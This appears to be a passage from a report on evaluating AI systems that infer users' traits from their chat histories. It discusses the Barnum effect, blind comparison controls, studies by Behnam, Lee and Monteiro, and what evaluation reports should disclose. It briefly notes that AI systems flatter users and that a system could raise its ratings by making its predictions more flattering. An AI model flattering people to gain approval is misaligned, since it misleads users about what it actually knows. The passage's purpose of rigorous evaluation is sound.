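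Behnam and colleagues conclude that the systems invent more than people reveal, but gaps in their reference may explain part of this result. They produced the reference with language models and then reviewed it by hand, and the process left out some material from the longest conversations. The systems scored worst on the two participants with the longest histories, so some additions may have had support in messages that the reference missed. An evaluator can settle this by checking each addition against the conversation, as the researchers did for the 7,176 candidate claims.

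### Why people recognize themselves in generic descriptions

A user's high rating of their own profile may be weak evidence that the profile is accurate, because people tend to accept vague, general descriptions as accurate accounts of their own personality. Psychologists call this the Barnum or Forer effect. *Would you be impressed* recounts a demonstration by the magician James Randi, who gave a class of students supposedly personal horoscopes. The students rated them as very accurate, then discovered that everyone had received the same one.

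*The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) notes that people often rate a description more favorably when it is presented as personal rather than general, even when the text is identical. Flattery and an appearance of scientific authority strengthen this effect, according to *Personality assessment usage and mental health among Chinese adolescents*. An AI system that compliments its users and claims to have analyzed their data offers both.

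Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, gave 238 people fictitious predictions about their investing behavior, supposedly from an AI system, astrology or a personality test, and measured how readily they believed them. In the study's reference group, the estimated validity rating for a positive AI prediction was 5.1 out of 7, and negative predictions scored 1.19 points lower. Since the predictions were all made up, a system could improve its ratings in a test like this just by making its predictions more flattering.

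An evaluator can correct for the Barnum effect by having people rate two profiles, their own and one of someone of similar age and background, without knowing which is which. If they accept 80% of the claims in their own profile and 70% in the other, most of the apparent accuracy comes from claims that fit many people, and only the 10-point difference is evidence of knowledge about the individual. The evaluator should first remove names and private details, and get consent from everyone whose profile another person will see.

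*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) would have been much more informative with this control. The study adapted the general user model described earlier to ChatGPT histories. Eighteen regular users judged 215 inferences from their own chats and rated 77.2% of them as accurate. Most participants felt more curious than distressed, and the average comfort rating was 4 out of 5.

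The 77.2% covers fewer than 3% of the 7,395 inferences that the system produced from 3,746 messages. Each participant chose about half of the inferences they judged because these stood out, and the system selected the rest as especially sensitive. The figure therefore isn't an accuracy rate for the system. An inference may stand out because it is impressively right or badly wrong, so this selection could have biased the result in either direction. The participants also knew that the inferences were about them, and had no one else's to compare them with.

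The study is more useful for understanding why particular claims failed. Participants rated 22 of the inferences as both inaccurate and uncomfortable. In one case, the system treated a detail from a job description the user had pasted into the chat as a fact about the user. In another, it inferred a habit from a single request, and the user objected, "I only asked you one time." Other participants described inferences based on class assignments or on messages from someone who shared their account.

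An evaluator who sees only the claim may find all of these plausible. They can see the problem by reading the source message, so reviewers should be able to open the evidence behind each claim. In 15 other cases, participants rated an inference as accurate but were uncomfortable with it, so even a true and well-supported claim may be one the system should not make.

### What an evaluation report should disclose

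A figure such as "92% accurate" is impossible to interpret without knowing whom the evaluator tested, what the system saw and who decided which claims were true. A useful report would include:

- how many people took part, how the evaluator chose them, and the base rate of each trait among them;
- what evidence the system had about each person, including any demographic facts;
- the source of truth for each trait, with its known faults;
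- separate results for truth and support, since a single "accuracy" figure can hide lucky guesses;
- how often the system abstained, both when the evidence was sufficient and when it wasn't;
- the results with demographics alone and with another person's traces;
- the number of claims at each level of confidence, the number that were correct, and an interval that allows for several claims about the same person;
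- results and counts for small groups, even if the counts are too low for a firm conclusion;
- the model version, the exact instructions, and whether "unknown" was among the permitted answers;
- for an AI judge, what information it had and how often people agreed with it.

The report should also describe what the evaluator left out and any ties the evaluator has to the company. Monteiro and colleagues published the numbers of messages, inferences and ratings, so readers can see how small and selective the final set was. Behnam and colleagues disclose that the ethics committee that approved their study belongs to the operator that held the data.

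Failed claims are worth publishing when privacy allows. The *RealCompanion* release includes the 455 claims that its second audit found unsupported, with the verdicts and the messages they cite, so other researchers can dispute the verdicts. This was possible because the ten participants had agreed to have their conversations released. Monteiro and colleagues did not have that consent from their participants, so they released artificial examples and aggregate results instead of the chats.
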